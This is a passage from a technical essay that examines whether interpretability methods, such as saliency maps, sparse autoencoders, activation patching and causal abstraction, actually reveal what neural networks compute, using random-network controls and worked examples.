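The verified features aren't necessarily the ones the network uses. The preprint from Vancouver states that they are, because the hypotheses came solely from the network. But the same explanations also led to nine hypotheses that failed one of the two tests, so a hypothesis can come from the network and still describe it incorrectly. The altered photographs showed thicker vessels, while the verified features are the number, length and cover of vessels. The features may also matter less in older eyes, and the Vancouver patients in the training data were 82 years old on average, compared with 43 in the verification set.

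Dieck and colleagues came closer to testing what a network uses by covering parts of 120 photographs with grey squares. The output responded strongly to the area around the optic disc in 80% of the photographs and to the centre of the macula in about half. Covering parts of a photograph is an intervention, but it too identifies only a region. The researchers then studied photographs that the network had classified confidently and noticed that the angles between vessels differed by sex. Yamashita's group had reached a similar conclusion from knowledge of the shape of the eye. This agreement strengthens the claim that the angles differ, but Dieck and colleagues did not change the angles to see how the network would respond.

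Two tests would be more direct, but Delavari and colleagues ran neither. The first would match men and women on the five features, as Badgeley and colleagues matched hip patients, and measure how far the network's AUC falls. The second would change one feature in a photograph, such as by lightening the ring around the disc, and record the network's output.

In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) applied the first half of their procedure to eyes damaged by diabetes. They matched men and women for age, ethnicity, disease severity and blood sugar, and trained networks that predicted sex with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The heatmaps highlighted the macula in women and the disc and outer vessels in men. The researchers suggest that diabetes may damage different parts of the eye in each sex,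 but they did not measure lesions to check this. Their 2023 article had cited a study of retinal photographs in which the main evidence was the macula for women and the disc for men, so the pattern may have little to do with diabetes.

Newer image-editing methods produce more realistic pictures. A counterfactual image is a photograph altered by the smallest realistic change that makes a classifier give a different answer. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) describes how to make them with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in small steps. At each step, the method uses the classifier's gradients, which indicate how its output would respond to a change in each pixel, to move the picture towards the desired class. The later article *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) used such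 images for eye diseases, and the same method could show which changes to a retinal photograph would switch a classifier's answer from "female" to "male".

Realistic edits can also mislead, because the generator has learned what retinas look like. If men's photographs in its training data tend to show more vessels, it might add vessels along with the change that the classifier responds to. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that an edited image may reflect the classifier, the generator's assumptions or artefacts of the optimisation, and that these are hard to separate. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) examines a related risk, that the edited retina no longer looks like the same person's. Counterfactuals are therefore another source of hypotheses, which researchers still have to test by measuring real eyes and changing one feature at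 a time.

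## Explanations of networks with random weights

Measuring real eyes can confirm a difference between men and women, but it doesn't test the method that suggested the difference. Researchers can test the method by running the whole analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the analysis still returns a finding, that finding must come from the method, the input or the network's architecture (how its layers are built and connected).

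The dead-salmon brain scan mentioned earlier is the model for this kind of null control. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) showed the fish 15 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person was feeling. According to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, the salmon came from a fish market and was in the scanner an hour later. For each of 8,064 voxels (the small blocks that make up a scan), the researchers compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest. The difference was significant at p < 0.001 in 16 voxels, several of which formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

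At that threshold, 8,064 tests on pure noise should give about eight false positives. The researchers had also smoothed the scan, which makes neighbouring voxels more alike, so false positives tend to form clusters. Once they corrected for the number of tests, no voxel was significant, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25. According to Live Science, Bennett wanted to encourage the minority of brain researchers who still reported uncorrected results to correct them.

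### Randomising an image classifier

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied the same idea to heatmaps, four years before Adebayo's study of hospital tags. To test whether heatmaps depend on a network's weights, they replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and recomputed the heatmap after each step. To test whether heatmaps depend on the labels, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it got more than 95% of them right. The network could only do this by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new pictures. A heatmap that explains what a network has learned should change in both cases.

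They measured the similarity of two heatmaps in several ways. Rank correlation compares how the heatmaps rank the pixels, and they calculated it both with and without the plus and minus signs of the pixel values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. Another measure compares the directions of edges.

| Method | How it scores a pixel | Result with random weights |
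|---|---|---|
| Gradient | By how much the output responds to a small change in the pixel | Changed (passed) |
| GradCAM | By a coarse version of this, calculated at the last convolutional layer | Changed (passed) |
| Guided Backprop | Like the gradient, but with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Stayed the same (failed) |
| Guided GradCAM | By multiplying the GradCAM and Guided Backprop scores | Stayed the same (failed) |
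| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | By multiplying a gradient, or an average of gradients, by the pixel's value | Signs changed, outlines remained |

The mixed result in the last row comes from multiplying by the pixel's value, which gives black pixels no score, as with LRP. The shape of a handwritten digit on a black background therefore appears in every heatmap, and random weights only alter the scores within it. In a photograph of a bird, the bird remained visible after the researchers randomised many layers, although the rank correlation with signs fell to zero almost immediately. Someone looking at the heatmap could easily mistake it for an explanation.

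Adebayo and colleagues also found that the heatmaps from Guided Backprop closely resembled the output of an edge detector. They used a one-layer network to explain why edges appear. The network slides a single 3 × 3 filter over the picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine results around it are positive. The pattern of positive results is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so even a random filter produces a heatmap with outlines.

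### Objections to the heatmap test

A later study, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights. This sensitivity may not be evidence in the methods' favor, because the study suggests that random weights may simply make the gradients noisier.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, turned this into a general objection. For two heatmaps A and B, one factor of the SSIM is

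(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. If A and B are unrelated, σ_AB is zero and the factor is close to zero. A method that ignored the network and gave each pixel a random score would therefore pass with almost the best possible result. Gradients in many networks resemble noise, so the plain gradient may owe part of its success to this.

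Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap should not change completely when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, whether or not their weights are random, so the heatmap should leave the lake blank in both cases. Some architectures also have connections that skip layers. In one of these, the outputs for 1,000 classes were still clearly correlated with the original outputs after the researchers randomised a layer, so the heatmaps should have stayed similar too.

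The team, which included Lapuschkin from the horse study, then replaced parts of each picture with a blurred copy and checked how well the heatmaps predicted the effect on the output. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. This reverses Guided Backprop's ranking in the randomisation test, so at least one of the two tests is a poor measure of quality.

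Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of pictures. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a heatmap may rightly mark it for both a random network and a trained one. The task is then a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures the researchers test. To remove this confounder, they made pictures with two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided Backprop passed this test, marking only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random one. However, the evidence consists of example heatmaps judged by eye, a kind of judgement Adebayo and colleagues had warned against.

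The argument about the lower layers no longer applies once every weight is random, and Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backprop's output didn't change even then. Yona and Greenfeld are probably right that this result depends on the task, so it doesn't show that the method fails on every task. But someone who gets the same heatmap from a trained network and a fully random one can't use it as evidence of what the network learned, even if it marks the right object. The test is useful for checking a particular finding but unreliable for ranking methods, because a method that outputs noise would pass it.

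### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

Researchers who study language models have a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. These rest on the hypothesis that a layer with n activations represents far more than n features, each as a direction in the space of activations, and that only a few features are active at a time. An autoencoder tries to recover these features from the activations alone. It has an encoder, which turns the activation vector x into a longer vector h of feature activations, and a decoder, which rebuilds x from h:

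h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of the matrix W_D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts both matrices and the offsets b to minimise the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations times a constant λ, which penalises the use of many features. With λ = 0.1, a reconstruction with a squared error of 0.2 and feature activations of 3 and 1 has a loss of 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. A perfect reconstruction whose feature activations add up to 9 has a loss of 0.9, so training favours the first reconstruction. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest feature activations.

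Neither term depends on whether a feature means anything to people or whether the language model uses it. The penalty can even favor a misleading feature. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the example of a feature for words that start with S. It may be active on 95% of such words but not on the rest, because other features already cover those words and activating both would increase the penalty.

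Researchers therefore score the features after training. In automated interpretability, a language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short description of the feature. A model then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active, and the score measures how often the predictions are right. In sparse probing, researchers pick the feature that best matches a known concept, such as positive sentiment, and measure how well that feature alone predicts the concept.

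In editing tests, researchers change the features and observe the result. They might copy feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the language model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. In spurious correlation removal, they train a classifier on biographies in which all professors are men and all nurses are women, so that it learns to rely on gender. They then switch off the features most closely linked to gender and test the classifier on balanced data. The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that this edit achieves. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, and a classifier trained directly on profession reaches 95%, the score is 20/35, or 57%.

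### Autoencoders on random language models

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares autoencoders trained on Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, with autoencoders trained on copies with random weights. These weights came from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 features and then judged whether marked words in new passages activated them. In the largest Pythia model, the AUCs for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions. In smaller models, the random versions scored lower. This agrees with an earlier experiment in which Trenton Bricken and colleagues could tell random and trained one-layer models apart.

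In a further control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector every time a word occurred, and the AUC fell to about 0.5. This suggests that the other scores depend on each token (a word or part of a word) always having the same embedding, the vector that represents it in the model. A token's embedding stays the same even when the weights are random, so it leaves a recognisable trace in later layers. An autoencoder can then find a feature that is active on one word, and such a feature is easy to describe.

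The researchers tested this by measuring the entropy of each feature's activations over different tokens. A feature that is active on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract features. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not show this rise. Trained and random models therefore have different features, but the interpretability score barely reflects the difference. A random model's features do respond to those words, but they become explanation artefacts when someone presents them as something the model has learned.

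Karvonen and colleagues made a similar comparison with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, using measures that rely on labelled concepts. Autoencoders trained on the random model did much worse at sparse probing and at removing spurious correlations, but only slightly worse on automated interpretability. The random model did better on one supervised measure, which tests whether switching off the features for one concept leaves classifiers for other concepts intact. Karvonen and colleagues warn that this measure may be misleading here, because those classifiers were much less accurate on the random model to begin with.

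They add that they designed these measures to compare autoencoders on the same language model. Part of the gap in sparse probing comes from the language models themselves, since a classifier that used all the activations directly was right 94% of the time on the trained model and 84% on the random one. This isn't a defect in a null control, where the aim is to detect what training contributed, but it means a higher score can reflect a better language model instead of a better explanation.

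### Autoencoders with random parts

Testing whether the autoencoder itself has found the right features requires a different control. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first used artificial activations with known features. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. They then trained four types of autoencoder with exactly 3,200 features each.

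When some features were much more common than others, as in real language models, all four types of autoencoder had an explained variance of about 71% (one minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the variance of the data). Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for every input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another type recovered only three of the 3,200. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the true features, although not all autoencoders fail this way. The true features in these tests were independent of each other, which is unlikely in a real model.

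In their tests on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained weights of Google's language model Gemma 2 but randomised parts of the autoencoder. These baselines came close to fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). They conclude that these scores aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features, but they don't reject autoencoders as such.

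These close results come mostly from a baseline that is only partly random. Its feature directions started at random and could move during training, as long as their cosine similarity to the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) The features could still learn a great deal within this limit. A feature with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

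Baselines with a completely fixed part did worse. In one comparison, explained variance was 0.58 with a fixed decoder and 0.60 with a fixed encoder, compared with 0.79 for the partly random autoencoder and 0.85 for the fully trained one. In editing, these baselines scored about 0.57 to 0.63, while the trained autoencoder scored 0.72 to 0.74. Explained variance and editing scores therefore do detect learning in the autoencoder, at least when the alternative is fully random.

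Sparse probing hardly distinguishes trained autoencoders from partly random ones. At one setting, the autoencoder with a fixed decoder scored 0.70, the same as the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. Karvonen and colleagues report a score of 0.65 using individual activations from the same layer of the same language model, without an autoencoder. A trained autoencoder that scores 0.72 improves on this by only 0.07, and a partly random one that scores 0.69 improves on it by 0.04, more than half as much. Sparse probing can distinguish a trained language model from a random one, but it is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the language model uses.

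### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* groups such problems into four types. One is estimation error, where a finding depends on chance, such as which data the researchers sampled or how many tests they ran. The salmon is an example, and the article reproduces it with BERT, an older language model from Google, after randomising all of its weights. Of the many directions tested in the activations, a number correlated with whether a film review was positive (p < 0.05). According to the article, a correction for multiple tests should remove these correlations, as it did for the salmon.

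Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the chosen form fits badly. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 when exactly one of two words is present and 0 otherwise, and a researcher tries to explain it by adding a score for each word to a constant. If all four combinations are equally common, the explanation with the smallest squared error predicts 0.5 every time, and more data would not improve it.

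A mismatch between measurement and claim means that researchers measure one thing and draw a conclusion about another. The article's example is a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts something from a network's activations. Successfully predicting a concept from a layer's activations doesn't prove that the network computed the concept there, since the information may already have been in the input.

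Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The article describes this as the deepest of the four problems because better statistics can't solve it.

### Comparing a trained network with many random ones

To guard against findings that random networks would also produce, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a formal test. Researchers choose a score for their explanation, such as the accuracy of a probe, and repeat the whole analysis on B randomised networks. The p-value is

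p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random networks match the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are just enough for a significant result at the 5% level, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

The article applies the test to three kinds of probe. Probes for positive and negative film reviews did better than guessing on every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better on any layer than on 100 random versions. Their lead over the random versions grew in the later layers, so those layers may contain something learned that the test was too weak to confirm. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers passed. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the words themselves and remains even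 when the layers are random.

The last experiment repeats one by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark on whether language models represent geography. A probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names. It explained about 45% of the variance using only the embeddings, and 38% after random layers had processed them. By the final layers, the probe did significantly better on the trained model than on the random ones.

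This control randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, so it tests what training the layers adds. The embeddings were also trained, and the 45% may well reflect something the model learned about places. A control that also randomised the embeddings would measure the contribution of training as a whole. Heap and colleagues included both kinds of control for this reason. A researcher who reports that a finding beats "a random network" has to specify which parts were random.

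### What passing the test leaves open

Some artefacts of this kind can remain even if the control randomises all the weights, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* goes too far in claiming that none can. At the 5% level, the test only guarantees that at most 5% of random networks pass. Someone who tests all 12 layers of a random BERT and reports the best result can get a significant one far more than 5% of the time, unless they correct for the number of tests.

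A finding that passes this test can still be a shortcut or a misread association, because a model learns both from data. The lower risk for asthma patients would pass easily, since it would disappear if someone shuffled the deaths in the pneumonia records and retrained the model.

Several different explanations can also pass the same test. The article gives the example of a tiny network in which the input X is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1. To test a proposed circuit, researchers commonly set everything outside it to zero and check whether the output stays the same. The circuit with only A passes, because Y = A = X, and so do the circuit with only B and the circuit with both. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, which nothing about the network can break because the two units are interchangeable. A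 comparison with random networks would not help, since all three circuits reproduce the behaviour perfectly.

A different intervention does distinguish the circuits. When X is 0, setting A to 1 makes the network output 1. The circuit with only B omits A and so predicts 0, which is wrong. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both units. Here the researcher knew which units to change. In a large network, one pathway may take over from another only in certain contexts, and finding the interventions that would reveal this is an unsolved problem.

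## Interventions that work through directions the model does not use

Comparing a trained network with random ones shows whether training contributed to a finding. To learn what one part of a trained network does, researchers usually change that part's activations, most often with a method called activation patching.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains the method with an example about landmarks. A researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations of one part, such as a layer, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing that part's activations with the stored ones. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the part seems to carry information about the landmark's location.

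A successful patch looked like stronger evidence than a successful probe because it changes the model's answer, so the model apparently uses what the patch copied. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the hope that a predictable change in behaviour in such experiments would reveal how the network "truly" encodes a feature.

Researchers also patch single directions, on the assumption, shared with sparse autoencoders, that features are directions. If a and a′ are the activations on two inputs and v is a vector of length 1, patching from a′ into a gives

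a + ((a′ − a) · v) v

The patch changes only the component along v. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains v until the patches produce the desired answers. But such a patch can succeed along a direction the model does not use.

### An unread unit and a silent unit

Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network that has one input x, three hidden units and one output y:

h = (x, 0, x)

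y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x, which reaches it only through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output, but it is always zero.

Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with input 5. The hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), which differ by (4, 0, 4). The component of this difference along v is 4/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. In general, patching from a run with input x′ into a run with input x adds (x′ − x)/2 to each of the first two units, and the output becomes x′.

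The patch succeeds completely, although the third unit still holds 1. Patching the first or the second unit alone would have left the output at 1. The direction v picks up the difference between the inputs from the first unit, which has no effect on the output, and changes the output through the second. The second unit is zero for every ordinary input, so no ordinary input could produce the state (3, 2, 1).

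### Names and facts in GPT-2

The team found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right answer is Mary. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. In layers 7 and 8, certain attention heads (parts that move information from one word to another) signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP of layer 8, a block of neurons between these two groups of heads, seemed to contribute little.

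Makelov and colleagues patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names. A successful patch reverses the position signal, so the model answers John. They measured how much each patch reduced the log odds of Mary over John, and how often the answer changed. A reduction of more than 100% means the model prefers John on average after the patch. The residual stream in the table is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

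| What Makelov and colleagues patched | Reduction in log odds | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP of layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

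The MLP has 3,072 activations but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are disconnected from everything that follows. The learned direction in the MLP lay partly in these dimensions and lost most of its effect without them. The direction in the residual stream, by contrast, hardly depended on its disconnected part. Patching the whole MLP slightly raised the model's confidence in the right answer. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they could still find a direction that worked, and its effect was even stronger.

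Makelov and colleagues also studied factual recall in a larger model, GPT2-XL. Patching along a learned direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction or patched the whole MLP. This may explain an earlier finding about ROME, a method that changes a stored fact by editing the weights of one layer. Peter Hase and colleagues had found that ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact, so a successful edit doesn't show where the fact is stored. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues could closely imitate ROME's edits by changing the activations along one direction, and this also failed without the disconnected part.

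The paper recommends looking for directions in the residual stream, which all information passing from layer to layer at a given word must go through, and checking more than the model's final answer. A researcher can remove the part of a direction that the model does not use and patch again, compare how strongly the inputs differ along the used and unused parts, and trace which components write to the direction and read from it.

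### Whether this is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the developers of DAS, accept that such directions are common but reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, and that a direction that includes some of this variation can still be a good description of how the network computes.

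Their main counterexample is the third unit of the tiny network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The output responds only to changes along (0, 2, 1), so the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a connected part (0, 0.4, 0.2) and a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching the connected part alone changes the output by 20% as much as patching the full direction, giving 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test the correct direction would count as an illusion.

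The 20% arises because the connected part has a length of less than 1. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line it spans, which means rescaling it to length 1, and this gives an output of exactly 5. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the result worse, but in this calculation it improves the result. The test still fails in the tiny network, because the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5 after rescaling. With a single output, only one connected direction exists, so the test gives the same result whichever direction it starts from. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the connected part can point in many directions.

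The other objections concern the experiments. Wu and colleagues regard changing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% right. They also point out that log odds can fall by half without any change in behaviour, for instance when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this, arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to one signal, so three parts with such an effect could together change the answer. A stronger objection, to the factual experiments, is that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and so may do no more than produce one particular answer.

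The two groups disagree more about the method than about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, patches to the residual stream changed about 70% of answers and patches to the MLP changed 4%. Like Makelov and colleagues, they concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. Wu and colleagues blame the training and evaluation, while Makelov and colleagues blame the assumption that a successful patch identifies something the model uses.

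They also differ on what an explanation should describe. Wu and colleagues treat a direction that can control the output as a fact about the network's causal structure. Makelov and colleagues want to know what the network does on ordinary inputs, but they concede that this depends on treating units such as the MLP as meaningful. In the tiny network, rotating the axes of the hidden layer makes the misleading direction look like the faithful one. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, which is hard to justify because the two have different roles. If the learned direction is taken to show that GPT-2 passes name position through this MLP, it is an explanation artefact, because the evidence is against that claim.

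### Comparing a direction with the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing the effect of any learned direction with the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. Copying involves no training, so it transfers only what the network computed there.

They prove that if the state is split into directions at right angles to each other, the effects of patching along each direction add up, at least approximately, to the effect of patching the whole state. In the tiny network, where this is exact, copying the whole state raises the output by 4, from 1 to 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 also raises it by 4, patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4, and patching the third unit raises it by 4. The first two effects cancel when the whole state is copied, but patching along only one of those directions leaves its effect uncancelled.

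A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state that contains it. If Δ is the difference between the two states and w measures how strongly the output responds to each unit, the largest effect of any single direction is

½ (w · Δ + ‖w‖ ‖Δ‖)

For the tiny network, this is ½ (4 + √5 × √32), or about 8.3, which is more than twice the effect of the whole state. The usual DAS training objective rewards larger effects, so it favours such directions.

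Tanyel and Ayvaz compared intervening on a learned direction with copying the whole state at 18,221 places inside six small language models. Intervening on the direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 places it changed the output even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, but most of these changes were small. Most of the excess effect disappeared when they instead trained the directions to match the effect of copying the whole state.

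They therefore recommend first measuring the effect of patching the whole state, then attributing any additional effect of a learned direction to the training objective. If patching the whole state has no effect, a learned direction is no evidence that the network uses that location. This check would have exposed the MLP direction in GPT-2, since patching the whole MLP had an effect of −8%. But the check considers only effect size. The misleading direction in the tiny network passes because its effect equals that of the whole state, while the effect of the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues trusted exceeds the whole-state effect (140.7% against 123.6%).

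### Matching any network to any algorithm

DAS belongs to a broader approach called causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) outlines the procedure. Researchers propose an algorithm and look for a mapping between its variables and the network's activations. They then change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and measure how often the two outputs agree, which is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

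The mapping, or alignment map, is usually a rotation of the activations, which assumes that features are directions. The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be a rotation, and Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction almost any network can be matched perfectly to almost any algorithm. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that the network solves the task, and that the algorithm's steps can be fitted to the order of the layers. It also assumes that every layer retains all the information about the input and can produce every possible output. Then a flexible enough map can work out both inputs from the activations and choose a state that gives the answer the algorithm requires. We learn nothing about the network from such a match, because the map does the computation.

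They also trained such maps on Pythia models, using the task with two names. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights and could match the algorithm to small trained models that had never learned the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most flexible map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, even though the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The accuracy of rotations followed the model's progress much more closely.

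The flexible maps did poorly when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training, which limits the conclusion. Testing on new names therefore catches at least some of these false matches, though the proof does not cover whether a map will generalise. Sutter and colleagues recommend restricting the maps to rotations if there is reason to believe that the relevant features are directions, but they have no general rule for how flexible a map should be.

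Even simple maps can produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested an absurd rule on Pythia-1b: a male subject takes a singular verb and a female subject a plural one, as in "the woman are". The model doesn't follow this rule, but one direction in its activations separates men from women and another controls the number of the verb. A map that joined the two made the subject's gender control the verb. The map was a rotation followed by a linear change to two coordinates, which allows stretching as well as turning. Rotations alone had a weaker effect. The model does use the direction for verb number, unlike the silent unit in the tiny network, but not for gender.

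A more plausible example comes from two-digit addition in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. The same kind of map found a feature for carrying the one, and patching it changed the tens digit as expected. But removing the two dimensions involved lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly seems to depend on them. The researchers suspect that directions found by probes could be misleading in the same way, which would also matter for experiments that inject a concept into a language model.

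### When other parts compensate

The addition result relies on removal, or ablation, which can make a part look unused when other parts compensate for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer during factual recall caused another to increase its effect. Earlier, when Kevin Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that usually copied the name in GPT-2, backup heads copied it instead. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such self-repair in several models and on ordinary text, but it was incomplete and varied from head to head.

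The name suggests that the other parts switch on in response to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of them were already counteracting the removed part. In an invented example, one part adds 3 to the log odds of the right answer, a later part responds to it by subtracting 1, and the rest of the model adds 4, for a total of 6. Removing the first part also removes the later part's response, which leaves 4. The total therefore falls by only 2, although the first part had directly added 3.

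To distinguish this from an emergency response, Ahmad and colleagues weakened the signal gradually. They used true and false statements in four language models and varied the strength λ of the truth signal in one or two important neurons, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed). A part that switches on only after damage should stay flat and then rise. A part that is always in opposition should follow a straight line:

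E(λ) = b + γλ

Here E is the later part's contribution to the right answer, b is its contribution when the signal is absent, and the slope γ is negative if the later part opposes the signal. Of 81 later directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two strengths in between fairly well. In GPT-2's name task, seven of ten heads followed the law, and all seven opposed the signal.

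The other three heads may work differently, and the 81 directions were not a random sample, because the researchers chose them for their link to words such as "true" and "false". Where the explanation holds, it changes how to interpret an ablation. In the invented example, the drop of 2 is the correct net effect of the first part in the undamaged model, and it would mislead only someone who wanted the direct effect of 3. With a true backup, which is inactive until something fails, the drop would understate both the net effect and the direct effect.

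For this reason, the small loss of accuracy in the addition experiment doesn't prove that Llama ignores the carry feature, as the researchers acknowledge. The loss was also slightly larger than chance would suggest, since removing two random dimensions left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points over ten trials. Patching two places at once can reveal some of the uses that a single patch misses. Tanyel and Ayvaz patched each place together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer, which usually raised the measured effect very little. Later layers could still compensate for both patches, and researchers have found self-repair there.

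## Trigonometry in networks that learned addition

Interventions on large language models are hard to judge because nobody knows exactly how those models work. Small networks trained on arithmetic are easier to check, since the task has an exact description and researchers can test every possible input. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined a network that adds modulo 113, meaning it gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

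The network was a one-layer transformer, a much smaller model of the same kind as today's language models. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in its input indicated that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. One might expect it to memorise those pairs and fail on the rest, or to add as people do and subtract 113 when the total reaches 113.

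At first the network did memorise, and it soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it suddenly improved on the others, until it solved nearly all of them. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. By then the network had learned to turn the numbers into angles, a method that fits neither guess.

### Adding numbers as angles

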